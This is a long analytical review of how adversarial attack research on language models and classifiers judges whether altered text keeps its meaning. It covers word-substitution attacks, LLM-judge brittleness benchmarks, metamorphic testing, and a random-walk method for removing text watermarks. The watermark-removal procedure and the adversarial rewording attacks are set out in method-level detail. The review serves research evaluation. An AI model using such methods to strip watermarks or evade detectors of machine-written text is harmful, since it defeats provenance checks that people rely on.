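Loose constraints also distorted comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler used looser constraints. When both used the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, 95.0% of the time compared with 91.1% under TextFooler's constraints, and 12.0% compared with 10.6% under the stricter ones, but it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

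False successes can also damage a model trained on them, because each altered text keeps its old label even if it no longer fits. Jin and colleagues reported that adding TextFooler's output to the training data raised BERT's accuracy under attack on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and found no significant gain in robustness. Adding TextFooler's texts also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, but adding texts made under the stricter constraints did not.

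The 10.6% on film reviews isn't the true success rate either, because strict thresholds also reject texts that people would accept. Herel and colleagues found that TextFooler with USE fooled a different classifier on 96.4% of film reviews from the same source, and on 41.5% after they removed the cases that people rejected. Their standard was more lenient, since a text passed at the midpoint of the scale, but the result suggests that the stricter settings exclude many real successes.

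### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger survey. They used nine word-level attacks, with their original settings, against sentiment classifiers. In the survey, 378 people judged over 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. Each person first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, and never both versions of the same text. They said whether each text was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it.

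People suspected 60.3% of the altered texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. They gave 28.1% of the altered texts a label different from the dataset's. They also disagreed with the dataset on 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks did not cause all of the disagreements on the altered texts.

The attacks failed in different ways. The table compares four of them with the original texts. The last column shows how people who saw both versions rated whether the meaning survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

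| Texts | Suspected | Given the dataset's label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PSO | 68.5% | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| Original texts | 21.4% | 88.8% | – |

BAE and CLARE take their replacements from a language model that predicts which words fit the context. This makes the text comparatively natural, but a word that fits can easily have the wrong meaning, and people labelled these texts only slightly more accurately than chance. TextFooler's texts looked altered more often, but people labelled them almost as accurately as the originals, with no statistically significant difference.

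This helps reconcile the earlier results. A rating of 2.47 is 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the low rating from Morris and colleagues. But Jin and colleagues also reported that people gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time, and that result holds up fairly well. Many of TextFooler's texts lost part of their meaning but still read as positive or negative reviews, so a sentiment classifier that mislabelled them made a real error. The evidence that classifiers fail on clumsy texts whose sentiment people can still recognise is much stronger than the evidence that they fail on texts that keep their original meaning.

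The 60.3% figure depends on how the researchers chose the texts. They sampled evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40%, and people grew more suspicious as that share rose. An attack that usually changes few words would probably do better in practice. The participants also knew to look for alterations, as in the SCOOTER study of images.

### Training an encoder to separate opposites

Raising the threshold does not stop an encoder from rating opposites as similar. Herel and colleagues instead built the Semantics-Preserving Encoder, which combines seven small classifiers trained on labelled datasets for tasks such as sentiment, emotion and grammar. The encoder averages the vectors that the seven classifiers produce for a text. Since "good" and "bad" point to opposite labels in a sentiment dataset, this training pushes them apart. The similarity between "This movie is so good" and "This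 movie is so bad" falls from 0.90 under USE to 0.63 under the new encoder, while the similarity between the first sentence and the version with "tasty" rises from 0.89 to 0.95.

The researchers ran TextFooler with each of three similarity checks and showed people 100 of the successful texts for each dataset and check. Each table cell lists the attack success rate followed by the human-adjusted rate, both in per cent.

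| Dataset | USE | BERTScore | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4 → 20.4 | 64.2 → 18.6 | 68.3 → 30.7 |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1 → 27.0 | 65.8 → 37.5 | 65.6 → 45.9 |
| Film reviews | 96.4 → 41.5 | 92.7 → 38.9 | 89.0 → 61.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5 → 7.2 | 89.8 → 7.2 | 87.4 → 36.7 |

People accepted between 8% and 43% of the successes with USE and between 42% and 70% with the new encoder. Even with the new encoder, more than half of the successes on Yelp reviews and offensive tweets were false.

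Some of the encoder's advantage may also come from the choice of tasks. Its training data included Yelp reviews and a film-review sentiment dataset, so it had learned the same distinction that two of the attacked classifiers made. This resembles the circularity that Tramèr and colleagues described for images, in which a distance that matches human labels already amounts to a classifier. The high score for "tasty" fits this explanation, since the new sentence keeps the praise but is odd for a film review. Such an encoder might do less well on changes to names, numbers or who did what to whom.

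### Checking entailment in both directions

Another repair replaces the encoder with a model trained for natural language inference. Such a model reads two texts together and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Entailment in one direction isn't enough, because a text also entails a version that leaves something out. In an example from *Focus On Facts* (2026), the statement that a person in an orange shirt is reaching up entails that a person is reaching up, but the second statement doesn't entail the first. If F(T) is the set of facts that a text T expresses, T₁ entails T₂ when F(T₂) is contained in F(T₁). Entailment in both directions therefore requires the two sets to be the same.

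In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared this two-way check with a sentence encoder on 100 rewritten chatbot responses. People judged whether each rewrite gave the same amount of actionable information as the original. The encoder accepted a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.8.

| Check | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 73.0% | 90.0% | 72.0% |
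| Sentence encoder | 71.0% | 88.3% | 70.7% |

Entailment was more accurate, but only by two rewrites in 100, which could easily be chance. Judging by the percentages, people accepted 75 of the 100 rewrites, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more often than either check. The checks are still useful as filters, since about nine in ten of the rewrites they accepted were good, compared with three in four overall, but each rejected more than a quarter of the good ones. The people were asked about actionable information, which isn't quite the same as meaning, and the rewrites were not designed to fool either check.

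### Encoders and meaning checks in 2026

Newer encoders are better at many tasks, but they still give opposites high similarity scores. In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026), a newer multilingual encoder gave dictionary definitions of opposites a median similarity of 0.84, the highest of any relation tested. *Focus On Facts* trained an encoder to ignore style and respond to facts, but on SNLI this training narrowed the gap in similarity between entailed and contradictory pairs from 0.22 to 0.08.

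In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested 19 encoders on sentence pairs that share almost all their words. Some pairs differ in meaning, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", and the rest mean the same. Deng measured the chance that a pair with the same meaning scores higher than a pair with different meanings, so guessing gives 0.5. Most of the encoders scored 0.55 to 0.65 on English pairs, and the best scored 0.70.

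Deng then had language models read both sentences together and trained a simple classifier on their internal activations. The classifier scored 0.90 to 0.96 for most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. The same kind of classifier stayed near chance when the model had read each sentence separately. This supports entailment checks in principle, since they also read both texts at once. But reading the texts together wasn't enough by itself, because some models that search engines use to compare a query with a passage also do this and scored only 0.55 to 0.64.

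Retraining an encoder on such pairs raised its score to between 0.87 and 0.93. However, its rank correlation with human ratings on a general similarity test fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.6, and it became worse at recognising duplicate questions. Training an encoder to detect one kind of difference in meaning may therefore make it worse at detecting others.

Researchers still use the older checks. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies BERT-era word-swapping attacks, with their similarity constraints, to questions in language-model benchmarks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents a new attack that relies on GloVe vectors to preserve meaning. Outside attack research, methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty compare its answers by either cosine similarity or two-way entailment, according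 to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026).

The attacks themselves have changed more. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) found that PromptAttack, which makes small edits such as typos and synonym swaps, fooled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in at most 1.2% of cases. The paper's own attacks, in which a language model rewrites the text in response to feedback, succeeded in 25% to 100% of cases. These attacks used a language model instead of the encoder to judge similarity.

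Many recent papers combine several checks. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o and human raters to assess a new attack on BERT. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) uses BERTScore, GPT-4o and three human annotators to assess texts rewritten to evade detectors of machine-written text. The annotators checked 300 pairs, and the paper reports that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and "topically faithful". Topical faithfulness is a weaker standard than preserving meaning, since a positive and a negative review of the same film have the same topic.

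## Language models as judges of whether two prompts mean the same

Rewritten prompts need the same check on meaning as rewritten film reviews. Researchers increasingly use an LLM judge for this check, a general language model prompted to give a verdict. They take a benchmark question with a known answer, have a program or another language model reword it, and ask the judge whether the two versions mean the same. If the model under test then scores lower on the reworded questions, they call the difference brittleness, or sensitivity to wording that shouldn't matter.

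If the judge accepts a rewrite that changes the meaning of the prompt, a change in the model's answer is counted as the model's error even though the question changed. Such false successes also inflated the results of word-substitution attacks.

### The case for the practice

The strongest evidence that this works comes from *Brittlebench*, a benchmark from Meta (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which applied 15 kinds of edit to six sets of multiple-choice questions. The edits include typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks, paraphrases and the removal of stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). Typos lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 from 74.0% to 64.7% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.6% to 74.4%. A single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

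The benchmark also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers version j of question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of all these values has two parts:

Var(Y) = Varᵢ(average of Yᵢⱼ over versions) + averageᵢ(variance of Yᵢⱼ over versions).

The first part reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second is the brittleness, which made up as much as half of the total for some models. An edit that changes a question's meaning can inflate the second part. Suppose a model correctly answers the original question and 14 edited versions, but fails a fifteenth whose meaning has changed. The variance over versions is then 15/16 × 1/16, or about 0.06, although the model has shown no brittleness.

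Romanou and colleagues had an LLM judge check 2,400 edited questions for such cases, and it flagged 5. Experts reviewed a sample of the riskiest edits and agreed with the judge on 94%. Three AI experts and GPT-4o also rated the quality of the paraphrases on a five-point scale. Their ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.678, which many researchers would call substantial agreement.

The models' scores also suggest that the paraphrases were mostly sound. Across three kinds of paraphrase, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 changed by between +0.1 and −0.4 percentage points. If many paraphrases had changed the correct answer, a model that got almost four in five of the originals right should have lost more. Most of GPT-5's loss of about 5 points on paraphrases therefore probably reflects real brittleness. This argument isn't conclusive, because paraphrasing may have made other questions easier and hidden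 some of the damage. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's rewording might help other models by standardising the language.

### Why 94% agreement can hide most of the errors

Raw agreement with experts depends heavily on how often the experts reject an edit. If they reject 6% of the edits, a judge that approves everything will agree with them 94% of the time but catch none of the bad ones.

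Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own overall approval rate but gave verdicts unrelated to the other's. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For the judge that approves everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 94%, so kappa is 0.

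Brittlebench gives no kappa for the riskiest edits, and it doesn't report how many of them the experts rejected or how many of those the judge flagged. Its other figures do give a minimum for how many rejected edits the judge approved. The experts reviewed about 840 edits and disagreed with the judge on 6%, or about 50. If those edits were among the 2,400 that the judge reviewed, the judge flagged at most 5 of them. It must then have approved at least about 45 edits that the experts rejected.

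In the best case for the judge, all 5 of its flags were correct and the experts rejected 55 edits in total, so it would have caught 9% of the bad edits, with a kappa of about 0.16. If the experts reviewed a separate sample, this limit doesn't apply, and we can infer very little from the published figures about how many bad edits the judge would catch.

A few per cent of bad edits could matter, because the measured losses are also only a few per cent. Removing stop words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.6 points. If 6% of those edits had changed the correct answer, and the model would otherwise have got 79% of the affected questions right, bad edits alone could account for a loss of about 4.7 points. This is a worst case, since a question that an expert rejects may still have the same answer. Bad edits also can't explain all the losses. Adding extra spaces between words lowered the same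 model's score by 6.5 points, and it is hard to see how extra spaces could change what a question means.

The 0.678 for paraphrases comes from a version of kappa for ordered scales, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ.

Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that people rated i and the judge rated j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. A disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

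About 98% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5, so they provide little evidence about agreement on bad paraphrases. The researchers therefore added deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to anchor the low end of the scale. If the comparison with GPT-4o included these, much of its kappa could have come from recognising a few obvious failures. GPT-4o agreed less well with the experts on the order of the paraphrases, with a rank correlation of only 0.447.

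### Agreeing with people who disagree

Bad rewrites are much more common when an attack searches for wording that causes errors. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, gave language models a passage and a question about it, then used several attacks to change the question until the model's answer no longer matched the passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether the new question was equivalent to the original, and rejected most of the candidates from one attack that used a sentence encoder as its filter.

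Two people applied the judge's instructions to 150 randomly chosen examples. Precision and recall are calculated by treating each person's verdicts as correct and "equivalent" as the positive verdict.

| Raters | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and first annotator | 0.680 | 81.5% | 88.0% |
| Judge and second annotator | 0.639 | 89.3% | 80.6% |
| The two annotators | 0.634 | – | – |

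These figures imply that the judge and the first annotator gave the same verdict on about 84% of the examples. That is lower than Brittlebench's 94%, but better evidence that the judge can catch bad rewrites, because the judge rejected almost half of this sample.

The judge agreed with each of the two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. If all three rated the same examples, the published figures imply that the judge was the only one to give a different verdict on about 8% of them, the first annotator on about 8% and the second on about 10%.

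The judge performs like another annotator, but that doesn't make it a reliable standard. The two people disagreed on about 18% of the examples, and on those the judge's answer necessarily matched one of theirs. Some of those examples may be ambiguous, and on others one person may have made a mistake. Where the two people agreed, the judge's answer differed from theirs roughly one time in ten, and these cases are better evidence of its errors. A useful follow-up would be to have the annotators discuss each disagreement and settle on an answer, and then to compare the judge's answers with those.

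The annotators also differed in strictness, with the first accepting about half of the examples and the second about three-fifths. One attack had a reported success rate of 70.3% against GPT-5 mini on one dataset. If the judge's approvals were wrong as often among those successes as in the whole sample, the success rate would fall to about 57% by the first annotator's standard and 63% by the second's. The true rates could be even lower, because some attacks used an equivalence judge to guide their search, which favours rewrites that the judge wrongly approves.

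### Same meaning or same correct answer?

Part of the disagreement may come from different criteria for equivalence. Romanou and colleagues count two questions as equivalent if the expected answer stays the same. Sharma and colleagues require that the two questions have the same meaning and the same correct answer, and that each entail the other.

One of their examples shows how these criteria can differ. The passage describes a debate over the cause of a 2017 earthquake in Pohang, South Korea. Experts first suspected the Yangsan Fault, the Korea Meteorological Administration later blamed the Jangsa Fault, and another institute pointed to an unknown fault. The original question asks for the initial suspected cause, so the correct answer is the Yangsan Fault. The first two rewrites in the table are hypothetical, and the attacks produced the other two.

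| Rewrite | Same meaning? | Same correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What did people first think caused the 2017 Pohang earthquake? | Yes | Yes |
| Which fault did people first blame for the 2017 Pohang earthquake? | No, it reveals that the suspected cause was a fault | Yes |
| What was the leading theory for what triggered the 2017 Pohang earthquake? | No, the leading theory need not be the first | Probably not |
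| The original question followed by the letter "A" | Arguably, though it now looks like the start of a multiple-choice list | Yes |

When the model MiniMax M2.1 was asked about the leading theory, it replied that it could not answer from the passage. The study presents this as a successful attack, but the reply is defensible, since the passage describes competing explanations and doesn't say which was the leading one. The judge could easily miss this, because it had to decide whether the two questions had the same correct answer without seeing the passage.

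Another edit published as a success changed "the total number of shares" to "the total number per share". The judge didn't need the passage to detect the problem.

The same-answer criterion suits multiple-choice tests, where the options and the correct choice stay fixed. Experts can also apply it more easily than a general question about meaning. However, it allows rewrites that make a question easier or harder. The second rewrite in the table, for example, adds a hint. A rewrite that removed a hint could lower a model's score, but the lower score would not show that the model is sensitive to wording alone.

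It can also be unclear whether an edited programming question still means the same. Word-level edits lowered the accuracy of the open model Qwen-32B on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run. A human programmer would probably recognise the intended names and repair them, so the task is arguably the same. But spelling matters in code, so one could also reasonably say that the prompt now specifies different names.

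The criterion a judge applies may partly explain why verdicts on small edits differ so much. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that applies 68 kinds of edit to a text. An LLM judge that compared meanings approved 74% of the tool's word-level edits, such as typos, synonyms and missing stop words. Brittlebench's judge, which checked whether an edit changed the answer to a question, approved 99.8% of the edited questions it reviewed. The two studies also used different edits and texts, so the criterion probably accounts for only some of the gap.

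### Metamorphic testing and its false alarms

Some tests trust the rewriting rule and use no judge to approve the result. Metamorphic testing, which software engineers introduced in 1998, checks whether a known change to the input has the expected effect on the output. For example, changing the sign of a number should not change its square, so a tester can detect a fault without knowing what the square should be. In general, a test consists of a rule

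R(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R′(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where R is the relation between two inputs and R′ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs of the system f. If x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two answers should match. Other rules expect a difference. Adding "not" to a statement should change the answer, for instance, and putting a review's adjectives in capitals should make its sentiment stronger.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules from 44 papers. They applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and the open model Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests. The models broke the rules in 18% of the tests.

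The researchers then divided 967 of these reported failures among themselves, checked them by hand, and found that 62% were real. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026), a column on the same work, gives the number checked as 937 but reports the same percentage. The sample included up to three failures for each combination of model, task and rule, so rules that rarely failed had as much weight as those that often did. The overall failure rate of 18% therefore can't be corrected simply by multiplying it by 62%.

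Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. In one case, an edit meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Simple programs made some of the changes and Hermes 2 made the more complicated ones, but no LLM judge checked whether they kept the meaning. The 38% of false alarms therefore shows how much can go wrong when edits aren't checked, not how often LLM judges make mistakes.

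Some of these false alarms came from comparing the outputs, so a judge of the input wouldn't have prevented them. For tasks with fixed labels or numerical scores, Cho and colleagues could compare the outputs directly. For free-form answers, they used a sentence encoder and counted two answers as equivalent if their similarity was above 0.8. The encoder sometimes treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. When the task was to name the relation between two people, "son" and "successor" could both be correct for Charles I and Charles II, but the test treated them as a contradiction.

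Repeating a test doesn't reliably remove these errors. Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests until each had ten results. Of the false alarms caused by faulty inputs, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real failures. Rerunning a test doesn't fix a faulty input, so consistent failure can be a sign of one.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, added a two-way entailment check to this kind of test. They report that people judged the original labels to be still correct for most of the rewrites that passed the check. But one of their examples, with an entailment score of 0.65 out of 1, changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". A sentiment classifier might well be right to give that sentence a different label.

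### One model in several roles

Sometimes the same model rewrites a question, judges whether the meaning has changed, and is then tested on the result, so its errors in the three roles may be related. For example, a model that treats "initial suspected cause" and "leading theory" as the same thing when it rewrites a question may make the same mistake when it judges the rewrite. When tested, it may answer the new question as if it were the old one and pass, while another model that notices the difference may answer differently and fail. Using one model in all three roles could therefore understate that model's brittleness and overstate the brittleness of others.

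None of these studies used one model in all three roles, but several used the same model in two. In Brittlebench, GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases, although it wasn't one of the models tested. The human ratings check its verdicts independently, but they don't show whether it would have been stricter with another model's paraphrases. In the metamorphic tests, Hermes 2 rewrote some of the inputs and was also one of the models tested, which Cho and colleagues acknowledge could have introduced bias. It didn't obviously benefit, since its failure rate of 21% was the highest of the three models, but it may also have been the weakest model, which could have hidden a small advantage.

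Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was both judge and test subject in the study by Sharma and colleagues. It had the lowest attack success rate of the five commercial models in four of six comparisons, which could mean that its role as judge gave it an advantage or that it was a strong model.

The researchers checked for self-preference when Gemini judged whether answers matched the passage. Its agreement with the two people was similar for its own answers (kappa 0.83 and 0.89) and for GPT-5 nano's (0.81 with both). This is reassuring about its judgement of answers, but they did not run the same check on its judgement of whether two questions were equivalent, where the shared misreading would occur.

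Tran avoided this overlap by using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and a different model for the rewrites. As a control, he also included edits that deliberately changed the content. The judge labeled 15% of these as having the same meaning as the original, compared with 67% of the edits that were supposed to preserve meaning. It could therefore distinguish between the two groups, but it still made plain mistakes. In one example, the rewriting model turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge labeled the two as having the same meaning.

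## Quality judges in attempts to remove text watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its output by slightly favouring some words over others, according to a secret key. Anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more of the favoured words than expected by chance. An attack has to remove this pattern without making the text worse, and researchers usually use a model to judge the quality. Unlike the judges of reworded prompts, this model doesn't check whether the meaning has stayed the same.

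### A theorem that depends on a judge

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand a patient attacker. They start from the observation that the attacker can use any unmarked response of equal quality, even if it doesn't paraphrase the original. If the prompt asked for an essay, for example, the attacker can use any unmarked essay that would earn the same grade.

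Let Q(x, y) be the quality of a text y as a response to a prompt x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting from a watermarked text y₀, the attack repeats three steps:

1. Make a small random change to the current text.
2. Have the judge score the new version.
3. Keep the change if the score is at least Q(x, y₀). Otherwise, discard it and try another.

The result is a random walk among texts that are at least as good as the original. After enough steps, the text depends on the kind of changes and the judge's standard, but no longer on the starting text or the secret key. The detector then flags it only as often as it flags unmarked text by mistake. If that false positive rate is ε, the attack succeeds with probability close to 1 − ε.

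The proof needs three assumptions:

- The judge measures quality correctly, at least up to the standard of the watermarked model's own output.
- Each random change has some minimum chance of preserving quality. This chance can be small, since halving it only doubles the number of changes the attacker has to try.
- Small changes can lead from any good text to any other without passing through a bad one, and the walk loses track of its starting point in a feasible number of steps.

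Zhang and colleagues support the first assumption with the principle that checking a text is no harder than writing one. A model that can write a good essay should also be able to recognise one, so the watermarked model itself could act as the judge. They state this principle "without formal proof" and expect it to favour attackers more as models improve.

They also tried the attack on three text watermarks. A small language model proposed the changes and a reward model judged them, with an extra check because the reward model missed errors such as repetition and incoherent phrases. The average detection score fell below the usual cut-off for all three watermarks. GPT-4, which was not used in these attacks, then compared the original and altered texts on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the altered version). The averages were between −0.07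 and −0.09, which suggests only a slight loss of quality.

When the small model tried to write such texts alone, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text in all 40 comparisons, so the judge's selection evidently mattered. However, the only check on the judge was another model, which may have missed the same kinds of damage.

### How often judges miss damage

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) checked such judges against people. They generated watermarked responses to 100 prompts and applied up to 20 successive edits to each. Several of the paper's coauthors compared the texts after the 1st, 10th and 20th edits with the originals, without knowing which was which. They rated 441 of the 795 altered texts worse than the original, 341 equal and 13 better. Texts rated equal or better count as "quality preserved".

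The researchers used 556 of these texts to train some of the judges and kept the other 239 for testing. They scored each judge with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The overall F1 appears to average the scores for preserved and degraded texts, weighted by how common each group is. The error counts in the last two columns of the table are derived from this overall figure and the published precision. The "public score" is a model's score on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models.

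| Judge | Public score | F1 | Degraded texts approved | Good texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained on the benchmark | – | 77.4% | 26 of 135 | 28 of 104 |
| InternLM | 90.6 | 69.8% | 35 of 135 | 37 of 104 |
| QRM | 94.4 | 57.0% | 72 of 135 | 30 of 104 |
| INF-ORM | 95.1 | 54.4% | 11 of 135 | 83 of 104 |
| Skywork | 94.3 | 26.4% | 135 of 135 | 0 of 104 |

The best judge approved about one in five of the degraded texts and rejected more than a quarter of the good ones, even after training on verdicts from the same study. The three reward models with the highest public scores did worse than a much simpler judge. Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, had an F1 of 63.8% when asked whether the second text was at least as good as the first.

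The reward models may have done badly partly because of how the researchers used them. A reward model gives a continuous score, so the researchers have to decide how large a drop counts as damage. Skywork approved every text in the test set, which suggests a badly placed cut-off as much as an inability to detect damage. INF-ORM made the opposite error and rejected four-fifths of the good texts. Still, a high ranking for choosing between different answers evidently doesn't show that a model can tell whether a few edits have made one answer worse.

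The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. The paper gives no figure for how often two people agreed about the same text, so we can't tell how much of the best judge's error comes from texts that people would also disagree about.

### Success rates before and after human review

Harel-Canada and colleagues then ran full attacks on three watermarks with seven kinds of edit, from single words to whole documents. The trained GPT-4o was too expensive for attacks with so many steps, so InternLM judged each edit. An attack counted as successful if the final text's detection score was within two standard deviations of the average for unmarked text.

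The attacks succeeded in 26.1% of cases by this automatic count, averaged over the 21 combinations of watermark and edit. Ten volunteers then compared up to 20 successful texts per combination with their originals. They judged 117 of the 289 texts (40%) to be at least as good as the originals. Multiplying each combination's success rate by its share of texts judged at least as good gives an average human-adjusted success rate of 10.5%.

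Review affected some combinations far more than others. The two in this table involve the same watermark and the same judge.

| What each step changes | Steps | Automatic success rate | Accepted by people | Human-adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single word | 1,000 | 57.9% | 1 of 20 | 2.9% |
| A whole sentence | 150 | 74.7% | 13 of 20 | 48.6% |

(The paper labels this watermark SIR in its results, but the detection scores match those it lists elsewhere for another one, KGW.)

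The two attacks look fairly similar before review, but afterwards the sentence attack succeeds about 17 times as often as the word attack. The acceptance rates are uncertain because each is based on only 20 texts, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the gap. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0% to 25% for the word attack and from 41% to 85% for the sentence attack.

Other measurements show what the reviewers probably noticed. The average number of grammar errors rose from 2.9 to 6.8 under the word attack and hardly changed under the sentence attack. InternLM's score also fell much further under the word attack, by 0.43 compared with 0.13. The benchmark test used a cut-off of 0.46 for InternLM. If the attacks used the same one, the word attack stayed just within it, and the tolerance was too loose to prevent the decline even though InternLM's score reflected it.

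People's ratings in *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (2025) also suggest that word-sized edits do the most damage. Participants rated texts from 0 to 3. One participant's ratings, for example, averaged 2.73 for untouched watermarked texts, 2.51 after sentence-level attacks and 1.37 after attacks on tokens, which are words or parts of words.

The overall average of 10.5% gives equal weight to attacks that almost never worked, but an attacker who knew which watermark was in use could choose the best kind of edit. The highest human-adjusted rates for the three watermarks were 18.1%, 22.7% and 48.6%. These are better estimates of the threat from this family of attacks, although they are somewhat too high because each is the best of seven results from small samples.

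### How errors build up over many steps

A judge that is usually right can still let through a badly damaged text, because the attack uses it so many times. Let p be the chance that a given step introduces a damaging edit and the judge approves it. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with repeated tries against a harm judge. With p = 1%, this is 18% after 20 steps, 78% after 150 and practically 100% after 1,000. For nine texts in ten to go through 150 steps without such an error, p would have to be about 0.07%, or one step in 1,400.

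The 1% is the product of two rates. If one in 20 proposed edits is harmful and the judge approves a fifth of those, then 1% of proposed edits are both harmful and approved. The best judge's false approval rate on the benchmark was close to a fifth. But the benchmark compared texts with their originals after up to 20 edits, so it doesn't measure the error rate for a single edit. The damage from one edit may be harder to notice.

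In a random walk, a quality judge's mistakes can accumulate in the same text, whereas a harm judge's mistakes affect separate answers. A later edit may happen to remove an earlier error, and comparing each version with the original limits how far the score can fall. But this comparison does not help with damage the judge cannot detect, which can grow with every step.

This calculation gives another explanation for the results of the two attacks in the table. If people reject any text that contains a harmful edit, an acceptance rate of 13 in 20 after 150 steps implies a p of about 0.3%, and so does a rate of 1 in 20 after 1,000 steps. The word attack could therefore have done worse only because it took more steps, even if the judge was no worse at checking single words. The two figures agree partly by luck, since the same calculation gives between 0.2% and 0.7% for these kinds of edit on the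 other watermarks.

Fewer, larger edits would leave fewer chances for error, but each edit would be more likely to damage the text. InternLM approved about 80% of the single-word edits and 36% to 54% of the document-level ones. With two of the three kinds of document-level edit, it rejected every proposal for 12% of prompts, so the walk never began on those prompts.

### What the experiments refute

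The results are good evidence that the tested attacks were impractical. They do not contradict the theorem, which assumes a reliable judge and a walk whose position eventually stops depending on where it started, because the experiments met neither condition.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the second condition separately. They took two responses to the same prompt, altered one of them over many steps, and had language models decide which of the two the result came from. The models identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, though the hardest cases needed a stronger model. The altered text was therefore still far from independent of the response it started from.

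They also doubt that small edits can connect all good texts. If *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a request for a story, many of the versions in between would be a muddle, and a strict judge would reject them. The high-quality texts may then fall into separate groups, with no path of small edits between them that the judge would accept. Zhang and colleagues had argued that a watermark needs a large supply of good alternative texts to choose from, so small changes should be possible wherever watermarking is. Their argument makes it plausible that some changes preserve quality, but not that such changes connect all good texts.

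A walk that loses all trace of its starting text is guaranteed to remove the watermark, but the watermark can disappear much sooner. Under the sentence attack, three-quarters of the texts lost one of the watermarks while remaining traceable to their originals. The tracing test therefore casts more doubt on the theorem's guarantee than on the attack.

The human review also has limits. The ten volunteers mostly had backgrounds in science and technology, and none was a language specialist. They failed a text if it was even slightly worse than the original. Two unaltered responses from the same model would often fail this test, because people would prefer one of them. The study didn't compare such pairs, so some of the 60% of texts that people rejected may have been only trivially worse. The theorem, in its main form, requires equal quality, but a student handing in a machine-written essay might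 accept a small loss.

A better judge could also change the result by letting fewer damaged texts through, which would reduce false successes, and by rejecting fewer good edits, which would let the attack make progress that InternLM blocked. Human review of the finished texts can measure how often the judge accepted damaged texts, but not how often it rejected good edits. The 10.5% is therefore an estimate for attacks guided by this judge, not an upper limit on what a random walk could achieve.

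### Results from 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, retested the random walk against six watermarks. On web text, it removed 79% of the marks that the detector had found. The detector had missed some marks from the start, so the walk removed a detected mark from about 66% of all outputs. Only a little over half of those texts, or 36% of all outputs, also scored at least 3 out of 5 from Prometheus, a judge model from 2024.

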